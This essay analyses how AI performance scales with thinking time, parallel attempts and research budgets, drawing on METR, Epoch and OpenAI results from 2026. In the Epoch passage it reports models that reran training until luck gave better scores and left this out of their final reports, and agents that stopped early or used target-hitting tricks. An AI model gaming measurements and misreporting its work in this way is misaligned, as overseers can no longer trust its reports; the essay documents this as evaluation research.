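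A developer can let a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train a new model to produce them with less thought. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, improved in a similar way. If this method works well for research, a model that has stopped gaining from longer thought could still help produce a better one. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of generating such training data has fallen sharply, but can't tell from public data whether AI companies have carried out the whole process.

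### Thinking that leaves no tokens

Token counts measure only the thinking a model writes down. Some of the work happens inside the network each time it produces a token, including the first token of an answer. On AI2D, a test about diagrams, Caldarella and colleagues found that the model MM-Eureka got 82.1% right without written reasoning and 82.8% with it. Many of the questions in their benchmarks needed no written steps.

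Models also differ in how much they achieve per token. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it matched the index score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 while using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000. Astra may have done more work inside the network for each token, or it may have wasted fewer tokens, so token counts alone can't show which of two models did more thinking.

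Unwritten thinking also distorts the curve for a single model. Suppose the work a model does without writing is worth 1,000 tokens. Going from 100 to 1,000 written tokens then looks like a tenfold increase, but total thinking rises only from 1,100 to 2,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 written tokens also looks like a tenfold increase, and total thinking does rise about ninefold. The early gains would come from a much smaller increase in thinking than the chart shows, so the later decline in returns would be steeper than it looks. This could also help explain why each doubling of the budget improved DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy less at the shortest budgets than in the middle of the range.

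### How to measure returns on a single problem

To find out whether returns on a single problem diminish, researchers would have to run one model on it many times and record when each run succeeds. They could then compare the chance of success in the first hour with the chance in the second hour among runs that failed in the first. In the example where the rate falls with time, about 18 out of 100 runs would succeed in the first hour and 3 more in the second. If the rate were constant and the same number succeeded in the first hour, about 15 more would succeed in the second. A hundred runs would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart.

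A test of how accuracy changes with thinking time would need problems whose answers a computer can check, including some that take the model days or weeks. Researchers would need to set the time limits at random, so that the model doesn't spend longer on the problems it finds hard. The model should keep its earlier reasoning, because otherwise the test might measure forgetting, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The time axis should count all computation, including any that produces no tokens.

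A constant success rate would mean that long thinking times remain useful, but it would weaken the case for serial thought in particular. If every hour has the same chance of success regardless of what came before, ten separate one-hour attempts work as well as one ten-hour attempt.

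## Whether one long line of thought beats many short ones

Ten separate one-hour attempts can replace a ten-hour attempt only if an hour is sometimes enough to solve the problem. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, has theorems about which calculations can't be shortened this way. In experiments on language models, however, many short attempts often do better than one long one. These results are compatible because the theorems describe the best a serial thinker could do, while the models in the experiments often use extra time badly.

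### Problems that need many steps in sequence

Imagine a thousand boxes, each containing the number of another box. Someone opens box 1, goes to the box whose number is inside, and continues for 1,024 moves. One person needs 1,024 lookups to find the final box, because they don't know which box to open next until they have opened the current one. A thousand helpers, one per box, need only ten rounds. In each round, every helper looks in the box that their own box points to and replaces their own box's number with the one they find there. Every box points two moves ahead after the first round, four after the second, and 1,024 after the tenth. The helpers do about ten times as much work as the single person but finish in about a hundredth of the time.

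The same trick fails for predicting what a computer will do. The helpers would need a box for every state the computer could be in, and a computer with only 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 states. Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a row of on-or-off cells. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and its two neighbours'. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, and a fast parallel method for predicting it would also give us one for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size).

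Liu and colleagues assume, as most computer scientists do, that no such method exists. Standard assumptions in this field can turn out to be wrong. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false in October 2026. However, that hypothesis concerned the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles, not parallel computing.

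Liu and colleagues' "serial scaling hypothesis" is that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and answering mathematical questions, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. The hypothesis applies less well to problems where every known method takes exponential time, because the main obstacle there is the total amount of computation.

### How a chain of thought adds depth

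A transformer that answers immediately can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, set by its number of layers. It can therefore solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of logic gates, some of which may take a majority vote of their inputs. Under standard assumptions, following the boxes is outside this class, so a model of fixed depth must fail once there are enough boxes.

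Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that writing removes this limit. With T tokens of reasoning, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Their proof uses one token per gate:

1. The model's position in the text tells it which gate comes next and which two earlier values that gate needs.
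2. The attention mechanism, which lets a transformer look back at earlier text, retrieves those two values.
3. The rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down as the next token.

Each result then becomes ordinary input, so the next step can use the full depth of the network again. This also explains why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately. The dots took up as many tokens as a real chain of thought but contained no intermediate results.

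Very short chains add little, because a parallel machine can try every possible chain at once and keep the one whose steps are consistent. If each token has two possible values, ten tokens allow 1,024 chains, which is manageable, but 100 tokens allow about 10^30, which is too many to try.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities depend on the length of its chain of thought. The middle column ignores constant factors, and the limits in the first two rows depend on standard assumptions.

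| Growth of the chain with input size | Tokens for an input of 1,000 symbols | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Little more; it still can't always tell whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Linear | 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can |
| Quadratic | 1 million | Whether a route exists through one-way streets |
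| Polynomial | A fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this kind, including one that required working out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. Even shallow models did well with a chain of thought, but without one, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Some of the models without a chain were also trained to predict the intermediate results but couldn't write them down and reuse them, so the benefit came from the writing and not just from more informative training.

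These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Training did find them for the shuffles, though Li and colleagues had designed the right chain of thought by hand and trained the models on it.

### Where short chains cannot replace a long one

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared one long chain with a vote among many short ones. In their test problem, a model is given two separate networks of points and must decide which of two targets is connected to a starting point. One chain of polynomial length can always solve this, but the accuracy of a majority vote over a polynomial number of fixed-length chains stays close to 50% on large networks, again under a standard assumption. Counting the votes adds only a fixed number of layers to the calculation, so the whole procedure still has fixed depth.

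They also analysed a simplified thinker that can only look up the neighbours of one point at a time. If each network is a single path 100 steps long, 99 lookups are enough to be certain of the answer. With 49 lookups or fewer, the thinker is right exactly half the time.

In one set of experiments, small transformers learned to search networks with several junctions, dead ends and detours. On the largest networks, models trained to write out a full search, including wrong turns, always found a valid route, while models trained only on shortest routes never did. Someone who picks branches at random has a 1 in 768 chance of taking the shortest route through such a network, so they would need about 530 independent attempts for an even chance of finding it. Each additional junction multiplies the number of attempts needed by four.

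Three larger models with about 32 billion parameters needed chains of thought roughly a thousand tokens long before they did noticeably better than guessing, and additional chains helped only beyond that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that once chains are long enough, adding more of them can become a better use of computation than lengthening them, because the returns to length diminish.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar result on their running-total task. At each turn, they had the model Gemma 3 12B answer many times without reasoning and took a majority vote. Together, the answers used as many tokens as a chain of thought would. The vote improved accuracy only slightly, while a chain of thought improved it greatly.

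### What models do with the same budget

A thousand people working in parallel can't imitate a chain of a thousand steps if each step depends on the result of the one before. But a serial thinker can imitate parallel attempts, as Sourbut pointed out, so the best serial strategy is never worse than the best parallel one for the same total computation, although it may take much longer.

A trained model may not use one long line of thought to imitate, say, ten separate attempts. It would have to ignore its earlier answers during each new attempt, then recall them all and choose fairly among them. In practice, its earlier text influences everything it writes afterwards.

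Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested this with three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared lengthening a single chain by adding "Wait", as Zhou and colleagues did, with spending the same number of tokens on separate chains and taking the most common answer. The table shows the results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic.

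| Method | Thinking tokens | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary chain | 385 | 82 |
| One stretched chain | 1,100 | 87 |
| One stretched chain | 16,000 | 70 |
| Separate chains with a vote | 16,000 | 92 |

The budget in the last row is enough for about 40 ordinary chains. Ghosal and colleagues found that lengthening a chain made the model's final answers much more varied. They suggest that the added variety helps at first, when the model is stuck on a wrong answer, but later moves it away from right ones.

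Adding "Wait" to extend a model's reasoning is a harsh test of serial thought, because the models had not been trained to use the extra time. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five reasoning models already wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. Adding "Wait" at that point mostly prompts more checking of finished work. A model that used the time to try a different method might do much better.

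Another comparison, *Scaling over Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), asked models to reconsider their previous answer up to 32 times or to produce up to 32 separate answers. It describes both methods with the same formula. If each new attempt has a chance p of success, the expected performance after N attempts is

F(N) = F_max × (1 − (1 − p)^N),

where F_max is the ceiling for that model and task. The next attempt adds F_max × p × (1 − p)^N, so the gains shrink exponentially. With a ceiling of 100% and p at 30%, the gain from another attempt falls below one percentage point after 10 attempts. With p at 5%, this takes 32.

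The formula assumes that a model thinking serially never abandons a correct answer. The experimental results for 32 attempts contradict this. All figures are percentages of problems.

| Model and test | One answer | In sequence: last answer right | In sequence: any answer right | Separate: vote right | Separate: any answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
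| 7B, AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.8 | 92.2 |
| 7B, GPQA | 41.9 | 46.5 | 58.6 | 56.6 | 90.4 |

With serial thinking, the smaller model reached the right answer at some point on 70% of the AIME problems but ended with it on only 30%. The larger model kept nearly all of its correct answers, and its scores with the two methods differed by one problem out of 30. The last column is of little use for GPQA because the questions are multiple choice with four options, so 32 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

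*Scaling over Scaling* holds the number of answers equal, but not the number of tokens. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) points out that even equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal computation, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones in its chain. One chain of 16,000 tokens requires about 40 times as many comparisons as 40 chains of 400 tokens. The paper nonetheless found that, for the same number of tokens, separate answers were much more likely than repeated revisions to include a correct one.

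### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments favour serial thought. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that, at equal computation, successive chains beat a vote among parallel ones. The sequential method combines all the answers in the sequence instead of using only the last, which protects a correct answer from a later mistake. Giving more weight to answers the model was more certain of sometimes helped further. With nine chains on AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 60.0% to 66.7%, a gain of two problems.

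*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested a method called sequential reward filtering. The model produces an answer, a scoring system rates it, and only high-scoring answers remain as examples for later attempts. Across several models and benchmarks, the method used computation more efficiently than independent sampling, especially on harder problems.

As in tree search, confirming each step before taking the next can save a lot of work. If a problem has five stages and an attempt has a 10% chance of getting each one right, solving it takes about 100,000 attempts on average when each starts from scratch, but about 50 when each builds on the stages already confirmed.

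The advantage depends on checking each stage reliably. If the checker approves a wrong stage, all later attempts build on the mistake, whereas separate attempts could still avoid it. Models that judge their own work without outside help often fail in this way. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) finds that such models tend to get stuck on "attractors", answers they repeat instead of exploring alternatives. It also argues that earlier work had not shown that serial revision by ordinary models produces better answers than parallel sampling.

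A good checker helps parallel attempts too. In the AIME results for the smaller model, at least one of the separate attempts was right on 80% of the problems, but the vote picked the right answer on only 53%. A perfect checker would have closed that 27-point gap. For formal proofs, a computer can do this checking.

Without a checker, parallel attempts help only if the model makes different mistakes each time. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of 11 attempts is right 92% of the time. But if it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. Copies of one model share the same knowledge and habits, so their errors usually fall between these extremes.

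Parallel attempts are the best substitute for a longer one when each attempt is long enough to succeed and someone can recognise a success. If a problem needs a longer chain of reasoning than any single attempt allows, they all fail, however many there are. Most of the evidence favouring parallel attempts comes from small models working on contest problems that fit into a few thousand tokens, so it is weak evidence about problems that take weeks.

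### Larger research groups

Research groups face the same choice between more thinkers and more time. Having n times as many researchers makes research n^λ times as fast, where λ is the parallelisation penalty. The table shows what different values of λ imply.

| λ | Pace with 100 times as many researchers | Increase in researchers needed for 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times |
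| 0.7 | 25 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 4 times | 2,154 times |

If the same researchers instead worked 100 times faster and never had to wait for anything, the pace would rise 100-fold whatever the value of λ. With λ at 0.5, that pace would be ten times what 100 times as many researchers would reach with the same total amount of thought.

One reason for the penalty is duplicated effort. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising directions and each researcher picks one at random, without knowing what the others chose. Ten researchers explore 9.6 different directions on average, 100 explore 63, and 1,000 explore nearly all 100. The first tenfold increase multiplies coverage by 6.6 (a λ of about 0.8) and the second by only 1.6 (a λ of about 0.2). A constant λ is therefore a simplification, and it doesn't produce a ceiling of the kind Trammell proposes. A single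 researcher with a good memory would never repeat a direction and would know the earlier results when choosing the next one.

Coordination avoids some duplication but takes time. Fred Brooks managed the development of a large IBM operating system, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. The people already on the project have to train the newcomers, and each added person has to communicate with the others, so the number of pairs rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among 100.

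Suppose each person spends 1% of their time on each colleague. A team of ten then has the equivalent of 9.1 people left for the work itself, a team of 50 has 25.5, and a team of 100 has one. Real organisations avoid this by dividing the work among groups that need little contact with each other, but they can do this only as far as the problem can be divided. Brooks's law also concerns people who join in the middle of a project with a deadline. A field that grows over decades has time to train newcomers and divide up the work, so its λ may be much higher.

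The estimates of λ are weak because historical data mix it with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a standard growth model, technology improves in the long run at a rate of

(λ / β) × the growth rate of the number of researchers,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology improves by 2%, the data show that λ/β is 0.5. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 fits as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1. Yet the first pair implies that a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would at first raise the pace 100-fold, and the second implies only 10-fold.

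The same problem affects the 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues found. Progress became 18 times harder if λ is 1, but only about four times harder if λ is 0.5, in which case the rest of the loss in output per researcher came from working in parallel.

To separate the two, economists would need cases where the number of researchers changed suddenly and nothing else did. Wartime research programmes grew quickly enough, but they also had unusual funding, urgency and access to talent. The exponents used in the debate about AI research, such as the 0.7 and 0.3 in the argument about slow corporations, are mostly judgements. For a thousandfold increase in researchers, those two exponents imply gains of 126-fold and 8-fold.

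## What longer work buys on research projects and open problems

A model answering a contest question usually gets no feedback until it has finished. An agent on a research project can run its code, see that an idea has failed and try another, using what it learned from the first attempt. If feedback keeps returns from diminishing, agents with tools should keep improving their results over hours and days.

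### People and agents with the same number of hours

METR's 2024 RE-Bench gave human experts and AI agents the same seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The ratio of the experts' scores to the agents' roughly quadrupled between two and eight hours and doubled between eight and 32.

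Some of the agents' early lead probably came from reading speed, since a person can spend much of the first two hours learning the code. The 32-hour figures combine several separate attempts, so they don't measure 32 hours of continuous thought. Up to eight hours, the length of a single human attempt, the people clearly gained more from extra time than the agents did. But those agents ran on models from 2024, and agents on newer models keep improving for longer.

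### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring this crossing point in money. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure depends on returns to spending diminishing faster for agents than for people. Once that stops being true on a problem, the curves no longer cross and the agent has no horizon there.

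METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors about six of their records and had an AI model estimate the hours of work that went into all 82. The estimates totaled about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

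The early records cost about $200 for each 1% speedup, because contributors mostly brought in techniques that other researchers had already developed. From the 19th record on, each 1% took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. That cost stayed almost the same as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Neither of the two contributors thought that experience had made finding improvements quicker. Their tools and intuitions got better, but there were fewer ideas left to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

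Human returns were therefore constant over this range in percentage terms but halved in seconds, since 1% of three minutes is 1.8 seconds and 1% of a minute and a half is 0.9. The hours are also uncertain, because the estimate leaves out about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation over a year that one contributor mentioned. The curve describes a community whose members could build on each other's records, so it can't show what one person would have achieved alone in 1,650 hours.

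METR then let six AI models work on the 78th record for up to five days and $10,000 each, including chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that METR could confirm when it measured them again. The two best models were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. At the human cost of $2,500 for each 1%, the same $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

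METR also calculated horizons for cheaper and more expensive human labour. The agent and the person achieve the same speedup at the horizon, so dividing the horizon by the assumed price of a 1% speedup from human labour gives the agent's speedup there, which is one point on its curve.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8: expenditure horizon | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
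| Opus 4.8: speedup at that spending | 0.12% | 1.32% | 1.44% |
| GPT-5.5: expenditure horizon | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |
| GPT-5.5: speedup at that spending | 0.16% | 0.92% | 0.94% |

Opus 4.8 had made nearly all of its gain by $3,300, and GPT-5.5 by $2,300. Spending four times as much added about a tenth of a percentage point for Opus 4.8 and almost nothing for GPT-5.5. The $14,400 figure is above the budget, so it presumably extends the final level of the curve. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work, but the flattening doesn't.

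The agents' experiments cost much more than people's did. The agents had constant access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would make the same speedups cheaper without making them much larger. The human contributors mostly tested ideas on a single chip, and the two whom METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." On this project, at least, people spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

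### Why a second run doesn't double the gain

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice does not double the gain. METR explains why with a model of apple picking. Suppose a tree has 20 apples on its low branches and 80 higher up. An agent without a ladder picks the low apples faster than any person, but neither it nor a second agent of the same kind can reach the others. A person with a ladder starts more slowly but can keep picking.

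The model fits what the agents did. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program, most of them new combinations of a few settings. Opus 4.8 kept adjusting dozens of settings after its last successful change. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a better way of loading data, was the kind of improvement people often contribute. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the remaining speedup came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

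On this account, an agent's returns diminish because it runs out of the kinds of ideas it can find, even when the project has many others left, and a better model can find more kinds. In another July note, METR (2026) suggests that new models tend to make the most difference at high spending, where they achieve scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, the newest models when the article was published. Later results suggest the curves have moved. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

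Better models also save time for the people who use them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Working with AI can speed up research considerably even where agents alone achieve little. This may partly explain METR's finding, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate.

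### When noise looks like progress

Feedback from experiments helps only if an agent can tell a real improvement from luck. Training times and test scores vary from run to run. A single measurement of a useless method will, on average, show no improvement. But if the agent repeats the measurement and reports only the best result, luck raises the score, and more repeats raise it further. A chart of the best score against spending would then rise steadily, with the familiar logarithmic shape, even though the agent had discovered nothing. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both produced curves of this kind on the speedrun.

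Averaging over many runs solves the problem, but smaller improvements take more runs to confirm. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so confirming a gain of 0.1% takes about a hundred times as many runs as confirming a gain of 1%. A project that has already made its large improvements therefore needs more runs to check each small one. METR took more than 40 measurements of every solution that appeared to make progress.

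A test by the research group Epoch AI shows what can happen when nobody checks. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper on that method.

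GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if you ignore that its method slowed down training. This gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Epoch's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report.

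Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, but they didn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 started building it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. An agent that had the right idea therefore still had to make it work and keep going when the first results were bad.

The comparison disadvantages the agents because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded. METR (2026) warned in April about the same bias in the speedrun, whose record omits ideas that failed. A fair human baseline would include teams that spent as much on a new training method and had nothing to publish. Even so, thousands of dollars of experiments produced very little here, and the agents' own reports would have obscured this.

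### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks when the criteria are clear. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original set, and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-5's time horizon in 2025 was a little over two hours, though on a different set of tasks.

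This trend compares successive models, not shorter and longer work by the same model. The horizon would still rise even if every model stopped making progress after a few hours, as long as each new model did more in those hours than the last.

The agents did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations and had its staff score the results. The staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

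A programmer whose code fails a test learns within seconds that something is wrong, but someone who designs a useless evaluation may not find out for months. Without quick feedback, an agent can easily spend its later hours polishing a bad idea. It may also stop too soon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. METR noticed something similar in the speedrun, where agents often declared themselves finished early and the software had to prompt them to continue.

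AI companies' internal figures are also lower than METR's time horizons. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours on everyday research work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because these extrapolations convert models' scores on a general capability index into horizons. But real tasks also tend to have unclear goals and results that are hard to check.

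### Three hours per result in mathematics

Mathematics has no noisy measurements or slow experiments, and a program such as Lean can check a complete formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch counted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, put the number of problems tried at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service.

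The three-hour figure is an average over successes, so it depends strongly on when the model stops trying. Suppose again that solution times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the quickest solutions take six minutes and the model stops after 16 hours, the average success takes 3.1 hours. If it stops after 160 hours, it solves 45% more problems, and the average success takes about 22 hours. An average of three hours, which is remarkably short for open research problems, can therefore mean that the problems were easy for the model or that it had a short time limit.

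The time taken by failed attempts matters as well. If each of the roughly 3,600 failures also took three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computation per problem on which it made progress. If each took 30 hours, it used nearly 300. OpenAI's average for successes is equally consistent with both.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's largest known effort on a single problem came a month earlier, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered one of its seven Millennium Prizes for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can form a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

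Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They proved that such a fluid can also break down. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

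If all the agents worked for the whole period, the totals are as follows:

| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | 100 | 10,000 |
| Hours | 50 | 88 |
| Agent-hours | 5,000 | 880,000 |
| Agent-years, running day and night | 0.6 | 100 |

Navier–Stokes took 176 times as many agent-hours as Euler but less than twice as much elapsed time. The estimate of 100 agent-years is probably too high, since many agents joined partway through. If an average of 5,000 agents were working at a time, the total would be 50 agent-years.

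The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried. Across 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens each, or about 41 per second over 88 hours. At three quarters of a word per token, each agent wrote roughly ten million words, which would take a person about 1,100 hours to say at 150 words a minute. By this crude measure, an average agent did about half a working year of thinking. A single line of thought may have run longer than that, because agents could continue each other's work. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour.

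The proof shows that a very large budget can still achieve something that a small one apparently had not. But the run had several advantages besides more agents and more time. OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of the problem, used its Codex software to share each group's best insights with the others, and switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The agents may have needed all of this, or a few hundred of them may have been enough once they had the Euler result.

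OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which made success look more likely. The rumour concerned the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Euler equations. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, while its Euler proof was completely different. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.

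Of the other 170 billion tokens, the Euler agents would have used less than one billion if they wrote at the same speed. The rest went to problems for which OpenAI announced no solution that day, though it had taken agents off some of those problems before the agents could make much progress.

### What the solutions cost

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) tried to estimate how much AI companies spent on computation for individual solutions. For the nine ordinary problems with enough data, the average was about $110, and the most expensive took 50 times as much computation as the cheapest. Turning a solution into a Lean proof cost about $940 on average over 49 problems. If these averages are typical, fully checking a proof costs eight or nine times as much as finding it.

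Binder assumes that solving such a problem would take a person at least as long as an average paper, or about 0.37 years of full-time research. At a salary of $100,000 a year, that comes to $37,000, more than 300 times the average cost of an AI solution. Famous problems have taken people far longer. Andrew Wiles, for example, spent seven years on Fermat's last theorem.

Navier–Stokes is far outside this range. Binder estimates that it cost $2.7 million, about 25,000 times the average. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives spoke of "millions of dollars". Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. These figures agree fairly well, since companies usually charge customers more than the computation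 costs them.

Binder's estimates leave a gap between $330 for the most expensive ordinary solution (if cost rises in proportion to computation) and $2.7 million for Navier–Stokes, a factor of about 8,000. Returns to longer work would show up in that range. A few dozen problems solved for $10,000 or $100,000 each, with a count of the failures at the same price, would reveal much more about those returns than additional cheap successes.

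### What a better model changed

Binder also ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts, and compared the percentage of open problems solved per year before and after May 2026.

| Rank of problem | Solved 1975–2025 | Yearly rate | Solved since May 2026 | Yearly rate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% | 39 times |
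| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% | 47 times |

In about six months, AI systems and people working with them solved 95 of the top 300 problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. At the old rate, that would have taken more than 25 years. About a third of the results were disproofs, much like the share in human results, so the models weren't just solving problems with easy counterexamples.

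This is strong evidence against one version of the view that returns to pure thinking run out quickly. Many of these problems had been open for decades, and a better thinker solved some of the problems in a few hours. The mathematicians who had worked on them had most of the same literature and needed no laboratory. Their returns had faded while thought alone could still find solutions, so their lack of progress did not show that further thought was nearly useless without some new kind of information.

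It is much weaker evidence that speed itself is what matters. The new models differ from mathematicians in what they know and how they think, and they also differ from earlier models. OpenAI described its internal model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A mathematician running a thousand times faster might have solved the same problems, or might have kept failing in the same way for a thousand subjective years. Both outcomes are possible under the apple-picking model, depending on whether the solutions were within that person's reach.

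The yearly rates also don't measure returns to thinking time, because they depend on when companies finished new models and how many problems they chose to try. A new model might solve every problem it can in the first few hours, then solve nothing more before its successor arrives. Several such models in a row would look like steady and very fast progress on a chart of solved problems against calendar time.

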